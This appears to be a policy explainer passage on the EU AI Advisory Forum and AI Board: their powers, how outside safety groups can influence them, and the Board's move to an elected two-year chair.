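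Forum members also discussed AI companions and AI agents as possible subjects for advisory work. The work on agents would matter more for frontier safety because it could cover break-ins, monitoring and loss of control, while the work on companions would mostly concern consumers and children. Safety groups with a seat should push for the work on agents now, before the Forum settles its programme.

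The Forum gives opinions and recommendations when the Commission or the Board requests them, according to the European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum*. It cannot issue a qualified alert, demand documents from a company or block a decision. It has a role in preparing standardisation requests, which could become its most useful function if the Commission finally asks for a standard for frontier models.

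Groups without a seat on the Advisory Forum will probably have to wait for one until mid-2028, when the first two-year terms end. But the Future of Life Institute's *The Advisory Forum* explains that the Forum can invite outside experts and stakeholders to its meetings and must publish a report every year. An evaluation group could write a short briefing on agents in a few days and offer it to a member. If the Forum used the briefing in an opinion, the group would have something public to cite.

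The AI Board has more influence, because its members represent national governments and the Commission has to consider its views on codes of practice and model evaluations. But the Board cannot designate a model or fine a provider either, and advocacy groups can reach it only through those representatives.

That may become slightly easier in 2027. The country holding the Council's six-month presidency chaired the Board's tenth meeting, on 18 November, but the Board then endorsed rules that call for an elected chair with a two-year term. The next meeting, expected in early March, will be the first under the new rules. That chair would have time to follow a technical subject such as outside testing, and should still be in office when the AI Office has to update the code.
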